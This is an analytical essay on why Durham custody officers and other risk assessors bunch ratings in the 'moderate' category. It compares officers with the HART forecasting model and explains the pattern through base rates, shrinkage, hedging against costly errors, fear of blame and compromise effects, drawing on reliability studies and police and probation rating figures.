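One of the clearest comparisons comes from *Life-threatening danger assessments of penetrating injuries in Eastern Danish clinical forensic medicine*, in which two assessors graded how far injuries had endangered the victim's life. Both assessors used one of the three main grades in 136 cases, and they chose the same grade in 111 of these (82 per cent). The study reports a weighted kappa of 0.87, and the unweighted kappa, calculated from its table, is 0.71. The assessors were judging past events, which is easier than predicting whether a suspect will reoffend within two years.

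Even so, the middle grade appeared in 24 of the Danish assessors' 25 disagreements. In Durham, the large size of the middle category mostly explains such a pattern, but the Danish assessors used theirs for only 31 and 19 cases. Based on their totals, we would expect the middle grade to appear in about half of the disagreements. Kappa was 0.42 for the middle grade, compared with 0.85 for the lowest and 0.74 for the highest. A case in the middle grade can go wrong at two boundaries, rather than the single boundary at either end of the scale.

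Quantity disagreement made up more than half of the Danish assessors' disagreement (14 of 25 cases), compared with a fifth in Durham. In 14 cases, the first assessor chose the middle grade and the second chose the top one, while the reverse happened once. A discussion about where the top grade begins might have settled much of this disagreement, whereas agreement between Durham's officers and HART would have required different classifications of individual suspects.

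Middle categories also account for much of the disagreement in other fields. In *Tool to assess risk of bias in studies estimating the prevalence*, pairs of raters judged whether health studies were at high, low or unclear risk of bias, and 35 of their 45 disagreements involved "unclear". That category can mean that the rater lacks information, so it is not a true midpoint. *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk* used a scale that ran from "not high risk" through "high risk" to a suspected or actual opioid use disorder. A model and the clinicians who reviewed the medical records disagreed about 54 of 180 patients, and the published percentages imply that either the model or the clinicians chose the middle category in 47 of those cases.

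The opioid study also has both comparisons one would want for Durham, between human assessors and between those assessors and the model. Two clinicians working separately chose the same category for 70 per cent of patients, and the model matched the clinicians' assessments also for 70 per cent. The model's kappa works out at about 0.55, far above Durham's 0.20, although the clinicians were reading records for signs of an existing disorder as well as judging risk.

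Merging risk categories can only raise the raw agreement rate, because some mismatches disappear and no new ones arise. But it also raises the agreement expected by chance, so chance-corrected agreement can fall. In *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*, 55 raters had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.580 on five levels of risk. When the researchers merged these into three, the figure fell slightly, to 0.545.

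Studies of violence risk usually report an intraclass correlation instead of kappa. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated, as opposed to differences between raters. Quadratic-weighted kappa has much the same interpretation, so Durham's 0.27 is the figure to set beside these results, at least roughly:

- Assessors using VERA-2R, a tool for violent extremism, reached 0.81 for their final judgement across 30 ratings, according to *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*.
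- Staff in Dutch secure youth care reached 0.62 for the risk of violence, as *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV* reports, although with only 30 cases the true value could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.80.
- Thirty-eight specialist British police investigators who used DASH to grade four domestic abuse cases as low, medium or high reached only 0.18. On a second attempt, after a reminder of what the grades meant, they reached 0.28.

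The British result is the most relevant to Durham because it comes from police officers using three categories. It suggests that officers may agree with each other about as little as Durham's officers agreed with HART. But the estimate is based on only four cases, and domestic abuse grades are partly decisions about who needs help.

Evaluators' scores can also correlate highly even when they often differ. *Implications of Static-99 field reliability findings for score use and reporting* examined how officials in Texas and New Jersey routinely used the Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. The correlation between evaluators' scores was 0.79 in Texas and 0.88 in New Jersey, yet pairs of evaluators gave different total scores to about 45 per cent of offenders in each state.

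*Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2024) reports an even higher correlation, 0.97, when 163 staff in Norway and Sweden rated three written cases as low, moderate or high risk. The cases differed greatly, which raises the correlation. For a boy called Farhad, 115 staff chose high, 31 moderate and one low, so two staff picked at random would have given him the same rating only about 65 per cent of the time. For a girl called Jeanette, 124 chose low, 12 moderate and none high. In none of the three cases did a majority choose moderate, so the study cannot show how well staff agree about people whose risk really is moderate.

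Written cases also give every rater the same facts, whereas police officers have to collect the facts themselves. *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse* found that victims' answers on the DASH form depended on which officer filled it in. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for those about physical injuries. Two officers who would give the same completed form the same grade may still grade a case differently after speaking to the victim separately.

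If officers are inconsistent with each other, no model can agree closely with all of them. But two statistical tools do not necessarily agree better than an officer and a tool do. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* compared two tools for sexual offending, Static-99R and VRS-SO, on 1,404 people. The two tools assigned the same level, out of five, to 35.2 per cent of people, with a weighted kappa of 0.27. Of the 44 people whom VRS-SO placed in the lowest level, Static-99R placed 31 at least two levels higher.

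The two forecasters in Durham may have been useful even though they agreed only weakly. Thompson reported accuracy of 53.8 per cent for HART and 52.2 per cent for the officers. Suppose that these figures cover the same cases, and that the two agreed on 56 of every 100 suspects, as they had in autumn 2016. Together they made 106 correct forecasts per 100 suspects. At most 44 of those were for suspects they disagreed about, since only one of two different forecasts can be right. At least 62 were therefore for suspects they agreed about, where both forecasts were right or both were wrong, so at least 31 of the 56 shared forecasts, or 55 per cent, were correct.

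## How weak evidence and base rates produce moderate ratings

Durham's officers rated 63.5 per cent of suspects moderate in autumn 2016, although only 48.4 per cent of the 2013 custody events had a moderate outcome. Oswald and colleagues took the officers' frequent use of the middle category as a sign of unease with the extremes. But an officer with little information about a suspect will also give mostly moderate ratings, even when answering honestly and without fear of either extreme.

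### Two yes-or-no questions

Of the 2013 custody events, 60.2 per cent led to a new offence within two years and 11.9 per cent led to a serious one. The form first asks officers whether the suspect will be arrested again, and then whether any new offence will be serious. For an officer who knew only these two figures, the more likely answers would be yes to the first question and no to the second. Those answers produce a moderate rating, which the officer would give to every suspect.

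An officer who rated everyone moderate would have been right in 48.4 per cent of the 2013 cases. HART was right in 62.8 per cent, so using the suspects' records improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Rating everyone moderate predicts about twice as many moderate outcomes as occurred, but it is still the most accurate single rating, since rating everyone low would have been right in only 39.8 per cent of cases. Good forecasts can have a different mix from the outcomes. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster with no other data will be right most often by predicting a dry day every time.

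Information about the suspect changes the rating only if it is strong enough to reverse one of the two answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an outcome given a piece of evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among people with that outcome as among people without it. The odds of a new offence start at about 1.5 to 1, so a clean record changes the first answer to no if it is more than 1.5 times as common among people who do not reoffend as among those who do. The odds against a serious offence start at 7.4 to 1, so the second answer changes to yes only if the evidence is more than 7.4 times as common among future serious offenders as among everyone else. Few facts on a custody record are likely to be such strong evidence. Officers who follow the odds will therefore give a fair number of low ratings and very few high ones.

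Most of the suspects HART rated high in 2013 offended again, but only about a third did so seriously. Even for these suspects, the likelier answers were therefore yes to reoffending and no to a serious offence, which together give a moderate rating. On Urwin's figures, someone who knew only HART's category for each suspect and always gave the likelier answers would have rated 69.4 per cent of cases moderate, 30.6 per cent low and none high. These ratings would have been right 66.6 per cent of the time, nearly four percentage points better than HART's, but a force worried about serious offenders would have no use for ratings that never identify one.

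Some people in HART's high group probably had a better than even chance of committing a serious offence. For one of the nine suspects Urwin examined, 414 of the 509 votes were for high. A rater who could see the votes and knew how they related to outcomes might therefore have given a few high ratings.

The form itself also makes moderate ratings more likely. In the data used to build HART, 48.6 per cent of the high group committed a serious offence, 40.7 per cent a lesser one and 10.8 per cent none. An officer with those odds in mind who had to pick the most likely of the three categories would pick high. On Durham's form, he would answer no to the second question because 48.6 per cent is less than half, and the suspect would be rated moderate. The form cannot move a suspect out of moderate in the same way, because when moderate is the most likely category, neither of the others can have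 a chance above half.

### Shrinkage towards the average

Many forms require a single rating instead of two answers. A simple model shows that weak evidence can lead officers to rate many people in the middle category on these forms too, even when the three categories are equally common.

Suppose each suspect has a true level of risk, *T*, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cut points at −0.43 and +0.43 divide the suspects into equal thirds. The rater cannot see *T* but sees evidence, *E*, such as the overall impression the file makes. *E* has the same mean and standard deviation as *T*, and the correlation between them is *r*. The file reveals the true risk exactly when *r* = 1 and gives no information about it when *r* = 0.

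If *T* and *E* are jointly normal, the estimate of *T* with the smallest average squared error is *r* × *E*. If *r* = 0.5 and a file looks one standard deviation worse than average, the best estimate is that the suspect's risk is only half a standard deviation above average, because part of what makes the file look bad is misleading. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average "shrinkage".

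The estimates have a standard deviation of *r*, so they are more tightly bunched than the true risks. An estimate lands in the middle third when *r* × *E* is between −0.43 and +0.43, which means that *E* is between −0.43/*r* and +0.43/*r*. The share of suspects in that range is

2Φ(0.43/*r*) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. At *r* = 0.5 the limits are −0.86 and +0.86, and 61 per cent of files fall between them.

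| Correlation of evidence with true risk (*r*) | How bad a file must look for a high rating (standard deviations above average) | Rated moderate | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 85% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 61% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 46% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 37% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0.43 | 33% | 33% |

The model assumes that risk lies on one scale, that the evidence is equally good for every suspect, and that the cut points stay fixed where they divide true risk into thirds. It also assumes that the rater knows how weak his evidence is and shrinks his estimates by the right amount.

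The result also depends on raters choosing the category that contains their best estimate. If they choose the most likely category instead, ratings no longer bunch in the middle, and the middle third receives only 15 per cent of them at *r* = 0.3, 24 per cent at 0.5 and 32 per cent at 0.7. With no evidence, the three thirds are equally likely. Even slight evidence of danger makes the top third the most likely, because it has no upper limit while the middle third is a narrow band.

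The bunching returns with Durham's form. Its two questions amount to asking whether the suspect is above the lower cut point and whether he is above the upper one. In this model, yes is the more likely answer whenever the best estimate is above the cut point, so the answers put the suspect in the same category as the best estimate does.

Durham's categories were not equal thirds, so matching the 2013 outcomes requires cut points at −0.26 and +1.18. At *r* = 0.5, the model gives 30 per cent low ratings, 69 per cent moderate and 0.9 per cent high. At *r* = 0.7, the shares are 36, 60 and 5 per cent. For comparison, HART's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.52 with the 2013 outcomes, with low, moderate and high scored as 0, 1 and 2. The correlation on a continuous scale would be somewhat higher, because sorting people into three groups discards information.

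The weakest assumption for Durham is that one scale can describe every offender's risk, because no single position on it fits a persistent shoplifter who is unlikely ever to hurt anybody. The argument from the two questions does not depend on the scale, because it uses only the odds of each answer.

### How a model can fill the outer categories

A statistical model's estimates shrink as well. When its predictors are weak, most of its probabilities are close to the base rate. But its designers can decide what counts as high after seeing how the estimates are spread. At *r* = 0.3, only 8 per cent of estimates are above 0.43. If the designers lower the cut point to 0.13, the tool will rate a third of suspects high. It will look more decisive although its evidence is no better, and fewer than half of the people it rates high will belong in the top third.

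HART's cost ratios had a similar effect, since they allowed a high forecast for people who would probably not commit a serious offence. The officers' form had no such weighting. In the University of Cambridge article on HART, Barnes describes the control over which errors to avoid that such ratios give as the real power of machine learning.

In the Durham comparison, if HART had given the more likely answers in autumn 2016, based on the 2013 outcomes, all 134 of its high forecasts would have become moderate. It would then have rated 71.7 per cent of suspects moderate, more than the officers' 63.5 per cent. The agreement rate would have risen from 56.2 to 66.1 per cent, and kappa from 0.20 to 0.26, with no change in the officers' ratings or the information HART used. The officers therefore rated more suspects moderate than HART did partly because of how the force chose to set up the model.

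### Do people shrink their predictions?

Experiments suggest that people often fail to allow for weak evidence. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, set out the rule behind the shrinkage model, that predictions should vary less when they are less accurate, and describe people breaking it. In one experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was described as tidy and unsociable. They were told that the sketch came from a type of personality test that such students did not trust. More than 95 per cent still thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a stereotype.

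Their example from the Israeli army is closer to police work. After several days of tests and observation, experienced officers predicted each successful candidate's final grade at officer training school. They knew from research that such predictions correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. Predictions properly adjusted for this weak correlation would have had 20 to 40 per cent of the spread of the actual grades. Yet in more than 200 cases the predicted grades were distributed almost exactly like the actual ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures. Durham officers who matched the spread of outcomes in this way would have rated about 12 per cent of suspects high.

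Unlike the imaginary officer who knows only the base rates, a real officer always has some impression of the suspect. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that 100 men included 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no description of a man, the group's members put the chance that he was an engineer at 30 per cent. After reading a description that gave no clue to his profession, they put it at 50 per cent. An officer who treated the second question on Durham's form the same way would be close to answering yes for a suspect about whom he knew nothing useful.

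People may be less likely to neglect base rates when they assign risk categories. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to pay more attention to base rates when the outcomes are sections of one scale, such as whether someone is good enough to win a fellowship, than when each outcome has its own stereotype. Low, moderate and high risk are sections of a scale, but many people also have a stereotype of a violent offender.

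In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) tested how far people revise their beliefs in abstract experiments, a more realistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. People generally revised too much when the evidence was weak and too little when it was strong. They suggest that people know which way to revise but not by how much. If custody officers do the same, their ratings will be too spread out for suspects with little on file, and any excess of moderate ratings will come from the suspects they know most about, which is the opposite of what the shrinkage model predicts.

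How people react to evidence also depends on the kind of task. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises research in which people mostly reacted too little to evidence when inferring the present state of something in experiments, but mostly too much when forecasting economic and financial figures in surveys, especially over longer periods. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports the same contrast among people given both tasks with the same information. A theoretical model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy evidence. Forecasting a suspect's behaviour over two years from a patchy record is closer to the conditions for overreaction, although none of this research concerned police officers.

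Experience may make custody officers' ratings more moderate. Ganzach and Krantz (1990), in *The psychology of moderate prediction. I. Experience with multiple determination*, found that people who had practised predicting from several pieces of information later made considerably more moderate predictions from a single piece. Custody officers have years of practice with cases in which many things affect the outcome.

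When people shrink their estimates, they move them towards common values, which need not be in the middle of the scale. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people estimated proportions. When the proportions clustered around two values, the estimates moved towards each of those values.

 

According to *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, people learn which values are common and lean towards them when they are unsure. In Durham, the most common outcome was moderate. In a force where 80 per cent of suspects never offended again, officers who leaned towards the most common outcome would give too many low ratings, whereas officers who disliked extremes would still favour moderate. Comparing forces with different base rates could help to tell the two explanations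 apart.

### The officers' high ratings

The table below compares the officers' ratings with what each account predicts. All rows except the first and last are calculated from the 2013 outcomes.

| | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes, 2013 | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% |
| Likelier answers, knowing only the base rates | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Likelier answers, knowing HART's category | 0% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
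| Shrinkage model with Durham's cut points, *r* = 0.5 | 0.9% | 68.9% | 30.2% |
| Officers' ratings, 2016 | 6.4% | 63.5% | 30.1% |

The officers' share of low ratings is almost exactly what the base-rate account predicts for someone with about as much information as HART. They gave high ratings about half as often as serious offences had occurred in 2013, which also looks like shrinkage. But at *r* = 0.5, the account predicts only about eight high ratings in 888 cases, and the officers gave 57. An *r* of about 0.78 would explain the high ratings but would also imply more low ratings than the officers gave.

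The two groups of suspects differed because the 2016 sample left out juveniles, but this probably matters little. If suspects in each HART category had committed serious offences at that category's 2013 rate, about 11.2 per cent of the 2016 sample would have committed one.

One explanation for the additional high ratings is that the evidence varied in strength. Most files may have contained little evidence about serious offending while a few contained a great deal, and officers may have known things about those few suspects that HART did not. Urwin expected that officers might be more accurate than HART at identifying high-risk suspects but make proportionately more of the most dangerous errors. Another explanation is that officers overreacted in the way Kahneman and Tversky described, answering yes to the second question because a suspect resembled a violent offender, even though that answer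 was probably wrong.

The outcomes of the 57 suspects would help decide between these explanations. If officers said yes only when a serious offence was more likely than not, and judged the odds correctly, more than half of the 57 should have gone on to commit one. HART had rated 14 of them high, 31 moderate and 12 low. At the 2013 rates for those categories, only about eight would have committed a serious offence. The follow-up results Thompson reported do not show how many of the 57 did.

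Officers could also be making two opposite errors that partly cancel, and a count of ratings would not show this. Kahneman and Tversky note that people tend to avoid extreme answers even when they are only converting a number from one scale to another, not predicting anything. An officer could overestimate the danger a suspect poses and still hesitate to give the answer that would classify the suspect as high risk.

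## Why raters avoid the highest and lowest categories

Avoiding an extreme rating can be a sensible way for an officer to limit the harm of being wrong. An officer who hedges in this way chooses the rating whose errors would do the least damage, even if another rating is more likely to be right. He may rate a suspect moderate despite being fairly sure that the suspect belongs at one end of the scale. Weak evidence can also lead to a moderate rating, but in that case the rating is the officer's honest best estimate.

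### The rating with the lowest expected cost

Suppose police arrest a man who is feuding with a former business partner. He plans to move away. If he does, he will probably stay out of trouble, but if he doesn't, he may well attack the partner. The officer estimates a 0.45 chance of no new offence, a 0.10 chance of only a lesser offence, and a 0.45 chance of a serious offence.

If every wrong rating costs 1, the expected cost of a rating is simply the chance that it is wrong. That is 0.55 for low or high and 0.90 for moderate, so either extreme is the better choice. But suppose the cost is the square of the distance between rating and outcome. Missing by one category still costs 1, but rating a man low who turns out to be high, or the reverse, costs 4. The expected costs are then:

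- Low: 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 1.90
- Moderate: 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.90
- High: 0.45 × 4 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.90

The officer's best choice is now moderate, the category he thinks least likely, because a moderate rating can never be off by more than one category. With these probabilities, moderate is the best choice when a two-category error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a one-category error.

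Durham's form had a penalty of this kind built in. If an officer rates a suspect low and the suspect commits a serious offence, both of the officer's answers are wrong. If the officer had rated him moderate, only one would be. An officer who just wants to get as many answers right as possible therefore treats a two-category error as twice as bad as a one-category error. For the man with the feud, this officer would answer yes to a new offence (a chance of 0.55) and no to a serious one (0.45). Those answers would make the man moderate risk, even though the officer was willing to use the extreme categories and thought a moderate outcome very unlikely.

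Hedging leads to a middle rating only if errors in both directions are serious. An officer who mainly worries about underestimating danger should rate the man high. If a two-category error is twice as bad as a one-category error, he should choose the high rating once an underestimate is about 1.2 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. If errors are weighted by squared distance, so that a two-category error is four times as bad, the threshold rises to about 3.2 times.

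### Fear of both kinds of mistake

Urwin suggested that Durham's officers chose moderate when unsure because they feared errors in both directions. A wrong low rating could have consequences for a future victim, and a wrong high rating for the suspect. She did not test this explanation. She also thought that officers might not be applying any cost ratios, but fear of both errors implies that they were applying some. Those ratios would differ from HART's because they would penalise both extremes, whereas the force had set HART mainly to avoid underestimates.

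This double fear would make officers quick to answer yes to the form's first question and slow to answer yes to the second. The fear would have to be very strong to change the rating in a clear case. Only 2.4 per cent of the suspects HART rated low in 2013 went on to commit a serious offence. For a suspect with similar odds, an officer would prefer a moderate rating only if a low rating followed by a serious offence was about 26 times as bad as a one-category error. In a borderline case, with a 50 per cent chance of no offence, a 40 per cent chance of a less serious offence and a 10 per cent chance of a serious one, it would only have to be more than twice as bad.

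Officers used the low category slightly more often than HART did, but this doesn't show whether they avoided it. The force had designed HART to forecast low risk cautiously, and the officers may have been similarly cautious. Their share of low ratings is also what we would expect from someone who rated honestly with about as much information as HART had.

Fear is hardly needed to explain why officers avoid the highest category, since the answer to the second question was more likely to be "no" even for the group HART rated high.

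Another difficulty for Urwin's suggestion is that suspects were affected mainly by the officer's custody decision. An officer could forecast a serious offence and still grant bail. But the forecast left a record of what the officer had expected, which could matter to the officer if something went wrong.

### Blame for a visible failure

When a suspect rated low risk goes on to stab someone, the rating is an obvious failure. It is much harder to recognise a high rating as a mistake after two quiet years, because supervision may have worked or the suspect may have offended without being caught. Staff who want to avoid blame therefore have a strong reason to avoid low ratings and much less reason to avoid high ones. Fear of blame alone should push ratings upwards, and will concentrate them in the middle category only if something else limits the number of high ratings.

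Probation staff in England and Wales work under this kind of pressure. When someone under supervision commits one of the gravest offences, the service may carry out a Serious Further Offence review. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of people under supervision commit an offence that meets the threshold for review, according to HM Prison and Probation Service's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance*. Yet as of June 2022, staff had rated 25.9 per cent of people high or very high risk. Even if everyone who committed a reviewable offence came from that group, they would make up less than 2 per cent of it.

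The other 98 ratings were not necessarily wrong. Serious harm is not the same as a reviewable offence, and close supervision may have prevented some of it. The figures show how rarely a reviewable offence follows a high rating, but not how much the prospect of a review affects ratings. Measuring that effect would require comparing staff who expect a review with similar staff who do not.

### The work that follows a high rating

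High ratings can create work. In British domestic abuse cases, for example, a high grade is followed by a conference of several agencies. According to The Week's *Dash*, a victim is classed as high risk after at least 14 yes answers on the 27-question DASH checklist, and officers can also use their own judgement to give a high grade below that threshold. Some forces send only cases above a certain grade to specialists, so the grade may determine whether anyone looks at the case again. Victims wrongly graded as standard risk may not get the help they need, according to College of Policing guidance.

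Some evidence suggests that officers adjust grades to avoid further steps. Research in Practice's *Policing, Child Protection and Domestic Violence and Abuse (DVA)* describes 2023 work by Myhill and colleagues, which found that officers lowered the grade when they felt an assessment was unnecessary. These officers may have wanted to save time, but they may also have been right that the case was minor, and we can't tell which from the downgrades alone.

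Workload gives staff a reason to avoid high ratings but not low ones, so on its own it should produce many low ratings. Together with fear of blame, it produces moderate ratings, because officers are afraid to write "low" and don't have time for the work that a "high" rating creates. The workload part of this explanation is weak in Durham, where a high forecast on the officer's form did not trigger any known extra work.

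Probation staff face a different workload problem. In the March 2026 version of its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), HM Prison and Probation Service tells staff not to set or change a risk level without completing a formal assessment. Busy staff might leave an outdated rating in place to avoid this work, but that would preserve low and high ratings as much as moderate ones.

### The middle category as "I don't know"

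A rater with no opinion may choose the middle category because it looks like an answer. *Middle alternatives revisited* tested this in a face-to-face survey of 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Interviewers asked each person one of three questions at random, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Each question had five possible answers, with "neither/nor" in the middle. Anyone who chose the middle answer then had to say whether they held a middle opinion or had no opinion.

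Only 16 per cent of them held a middle opinion on the Commission, 13 per cent on nanotechnology and 25 per cent on genetically modified food. Most of the rest had no opinion. Interviewers would have recorded a "don't know", but the cards listing the answers did not include it.

To check whether the cards were the cause, the researchers repeated two of the questions with 2,084 new people and gave half of them a card that included "don't know". On the Commission question, this raised the share of "don't know" answers by seven percentage points. It did not reduce the share choosing the middle on that question or on the one about genetically modified food. People who used the middle to conceal a lack of opinion tended to claim more interest in the subject than those who said they did not know. The researchers concluded that people were saving face because they felt they ought to have a view.

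Custody officers may feel this even more strongly, since judging suspects is part of their job. But the survey deliberately used obscure subjects, and "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is true of someone with no opinion. "Moderate risk," however, is a claim about the suspect, and a survey answer such as keeping marijuana laws the way they are also expresses an opinion. When earlier researchers offered middle answers of that sort, the share of people saying "don't know" fell by only about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

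Durham's officers also never saw a middle option, because they answered two yes-or-no questions. An officer who wanted to express ignorance by choosing "moderate" would have needed to know how the answers would be combined. Some officers probably knew this, because the force was already using the categories for its diversion programme. The idea that raters choose the middle category to express ignorance fits better in services where staff choose "medium" directly from a list.

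### The middle category as a compromise

People also choose an option because it lies between two others. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, asked 106 people to choose between two cameras priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and they split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a third camera, at $469.99. Of these, 57 per cent chose the $239.99 camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. The cheapest camera lost more than half of its share, even though the new camera should have drawn mainly from the $239.99 one, the closest to it, if people simply picked the camera they valued most.

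Simonson and Tversky suggest that people avoid extreme options because they compare the options with each other and give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages. The cheapest camera is much worse than the best one, which is much more expensive. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either.

An extreme option can have this effect even when nobody can choose it. In one experiment, everyone chose between the same two calculator batteries, and longer life came with a greater risk of corrosion. When people also saw an unavailable battery with an even shorter life, 34 per cent chose the longer-lasting of the two. That share was 60 per cent when the unavailable battery had an even longer life. By the same logic, a "very high" category that staff hardly ever use could make them more willing to choose "high".

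Sometimes people avoid only one of the extremes. When people chose between a cheap cassette player and a top model, 51 per cent took the cheap one. When a mid-range player was added, 48 per cent took it, 43 per cent took the top model and only 9 per cent took the cheap one. People seemed to mind the lowest quality more than the highest price. Durham's officers likewise used only one extreme less often than HART did, but it was the high one.

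*Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments in which people judged a legal option more favourably when it was between two others than when it was at one end. A judge choosing a punishment could reasonably see a compromise as fair. A forecaster has less excuse for favouring the middle, because a risk rating can turn out to be wrong, and adding a category to the form does not change what the suspect will do.

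Simonson and Tversky expected the compromise effect to be weaker in people who already have firm preferences. An experienced officer with a settled idea of what makes a suspect dangerous might be harder to influence than a student choosing a camera. The compromise explanation also requires officers to see three options, and Durham's officers did not.

### Ratings in domestic abuse and probation work

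In all the domestic abuse figures below, and in the probation figures for 2003, the lowest category was far larger than the middle one. If raters generally dislike extremes, the middle category should instead be the largest in most services.

**Ratings by police and probation staff (per cent)**

| | Low or standard | Moderate or medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durham custody officers, 2016 | 30.1 | 63.5 | 6.4 | – |
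| Partner abuse, large city force, 2013–15 | 76.2 | 20.1 | 3.7 | – |
| Other domestic abuse, same force | 82.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 | – |
| Domestic abuse, Leicestershire, 2013 | 75 | 18 | 7 | – |
| Probation, four areas, 2003 | 68.0 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Prison and probation, 2018 | 27.9 | 51.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Prison and probation, 2022 | 20.4 | 53.7 | 25.0 | 0.9 |

The city force's figures come from *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019), which examined 41,570 cases between partners or former partners and 19,510 between other people. The study included only pairs with no recorded incident in the previous two years, which may have kept the grades low. But the distribution was similar among the 942 active cases in Leicestershire that the police inspectorate, HMIC, counted in *Leicestershire Approach to Tackling Domestic Abuse* (2014).

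DASH is a form of structured professional judgement (also called structured clinical judgement), in which staff work through a fixed set of questions but choose the final category themselves. The official definitions help to explain why they choose "standard" so often. "Standard" means there is no evidence that serious harm is likely, "medium" means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and "high" means it could happen at any time. "Standard" and "medium" therefore both describe cases where serious harm is unlikely.

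Serious harm was rare. According to police records, 5.6 per cent of victims in partner cases suffered it again within a year. Officers graded 3.7 per cent of victims in these cases "high", not far below the share later harmed. In other domestic abuse cases, they graded slightly more victims "high" than the 1.5 per cent who were later harmed. If officers had reserved "high" for victims who were more likely than not to suffer serious harm, they would probably have used it less. The number of high grades is therefore little evidence that officers were reluctant to use the top category.

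The larger problem was accuracy, as Turner and colleagues concluded that officers' grades were little better than random at predicting serious harm. But in a newer study, researchers from Swansea and Cardiff examined 1,000 cases with Dyfed-Powys Police and found that DASH effectively predicted deadly abuse (Symonds, 2025, *Study puts spotlight on assessment tool used to predict deadly domestic abuse*). Both conclusions may be true, since they concern different outcomes.

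A small top category makes many misses unavoidable. The Centre for Economic Performance found 1,917 repeat attacks in 16,203 domestic abuse cases, and DASH had failed to class the perpetrator as high risk in at least 1,700 of those attacks. If the police graded 3.7 per cent of cases high, as in Turner's partner cases, they would have graded about 600 high. Even perfect forecasters would have missed about 1,300 repeat attacks. Some of the lower grades may also have been correct, because not every repeat attack involves serious harm.

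Probation ratings now cluster in the middle, but in 2003 two-thirds of people were rated low risk, according to figures a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, *Probation Service*). Those figures cover about 5,000 assessments from four areas that had begun to use a new assessment system, and the minister warned that they might not be typical. The 2018 and 2022 figures, from *The Risk of Serious Harm of the prison and probation caseload* (2023), cover about 250,000 people each and include prisoners. The increase in medium ratings since 2003 could therefore reflect different offenders as well as different habits among staff.

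Part of the bunching may also come from how the service combines ratings. Staff using the main assessment system separately rate the risk to children, known adults, the public and staff, and the highest of the four ratings becomes the overall rating. Suppose that for each group they rate 70 per cent of offenders low, 25 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If the four ratings were independent, 24 per cent of offenders would be low overall, 57 per cent medium and 19 per cent high. Ratings of the same person are likely to be similar, which would weaken the effect, but the rule can still move many people out of the low category even if staff don't dislike giving low ratings.

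The share rated medium risk in 2022 was largest for people convicted of common assault and battery, at 76.4 per cent. For inflicting grievous bodily harm without intent, it was 57.2 per cent, and another 39.7 per cent were rated high or very high. Staff were evidently willing to use the top categories when the offence justified it. Nordic care staff did the same in the study by Laake and colleagues, where moderate was not the majority choice in any of three written cases.

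Between 2018 and 2022, low ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points and high or very high ratings rose by 5.4, as we would expect if officers increasingly feared blame. A change in how work was divided could also have contributed. Until June 2021, Community Rehabilitation Companies supervised many offenders but did not normally take those rated high or very high, so a high rating helped determine which organisation supervised an offender. Reunification ended that arrangement, removing one possible reason to keep a rating below high.

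But most of the change coincided with better records. The share of offenders whose history of domestic violence was unknown fell from 28 to 16 per cent, and staff rated about half of that group low in both years. If the proportions of known perpetrators, known non-perpetrators and unknowns had stayed at their 2018 levels, low ratings would have fallen by only about 2.4 points and high or very high ratings would have risen by about 2.2. The service lists several possible causes, including changes in the caseload, guidance and management, and "gradual drift in norms and expectations". The published totals don't show how much each contributed.

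The distributions do not suggest that raters generally avoid the extreme categories. Police grading domestic abuse put at least three-quarters of cases in the lowest category, even though a mistake could endanger the victim. They may do so because workload outweighs their fear of being wrong, or because most victims do not suffer recorded serious harm within a year.

### Telling hedging apart from weak evidence

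Counts of ratings fit too many explanations, so a better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could randomly assign officers to different versions of an exercise in which they rate real, anonymised case files with known outcomes. The results would not affect how any suspect is treated.

The most direct way to find out why an officer chose the middle category is to ask for probabilities as well. An officer with little evidence might give chances close to the base rates, such as 40 per cent for no new offence, 48 for a lesser one and 12 for a serious one. An officer hedging about the man with the feud would give 45, 10 and 45. Both officers would choose moderate, so the category alone wouldn't distinguish them.

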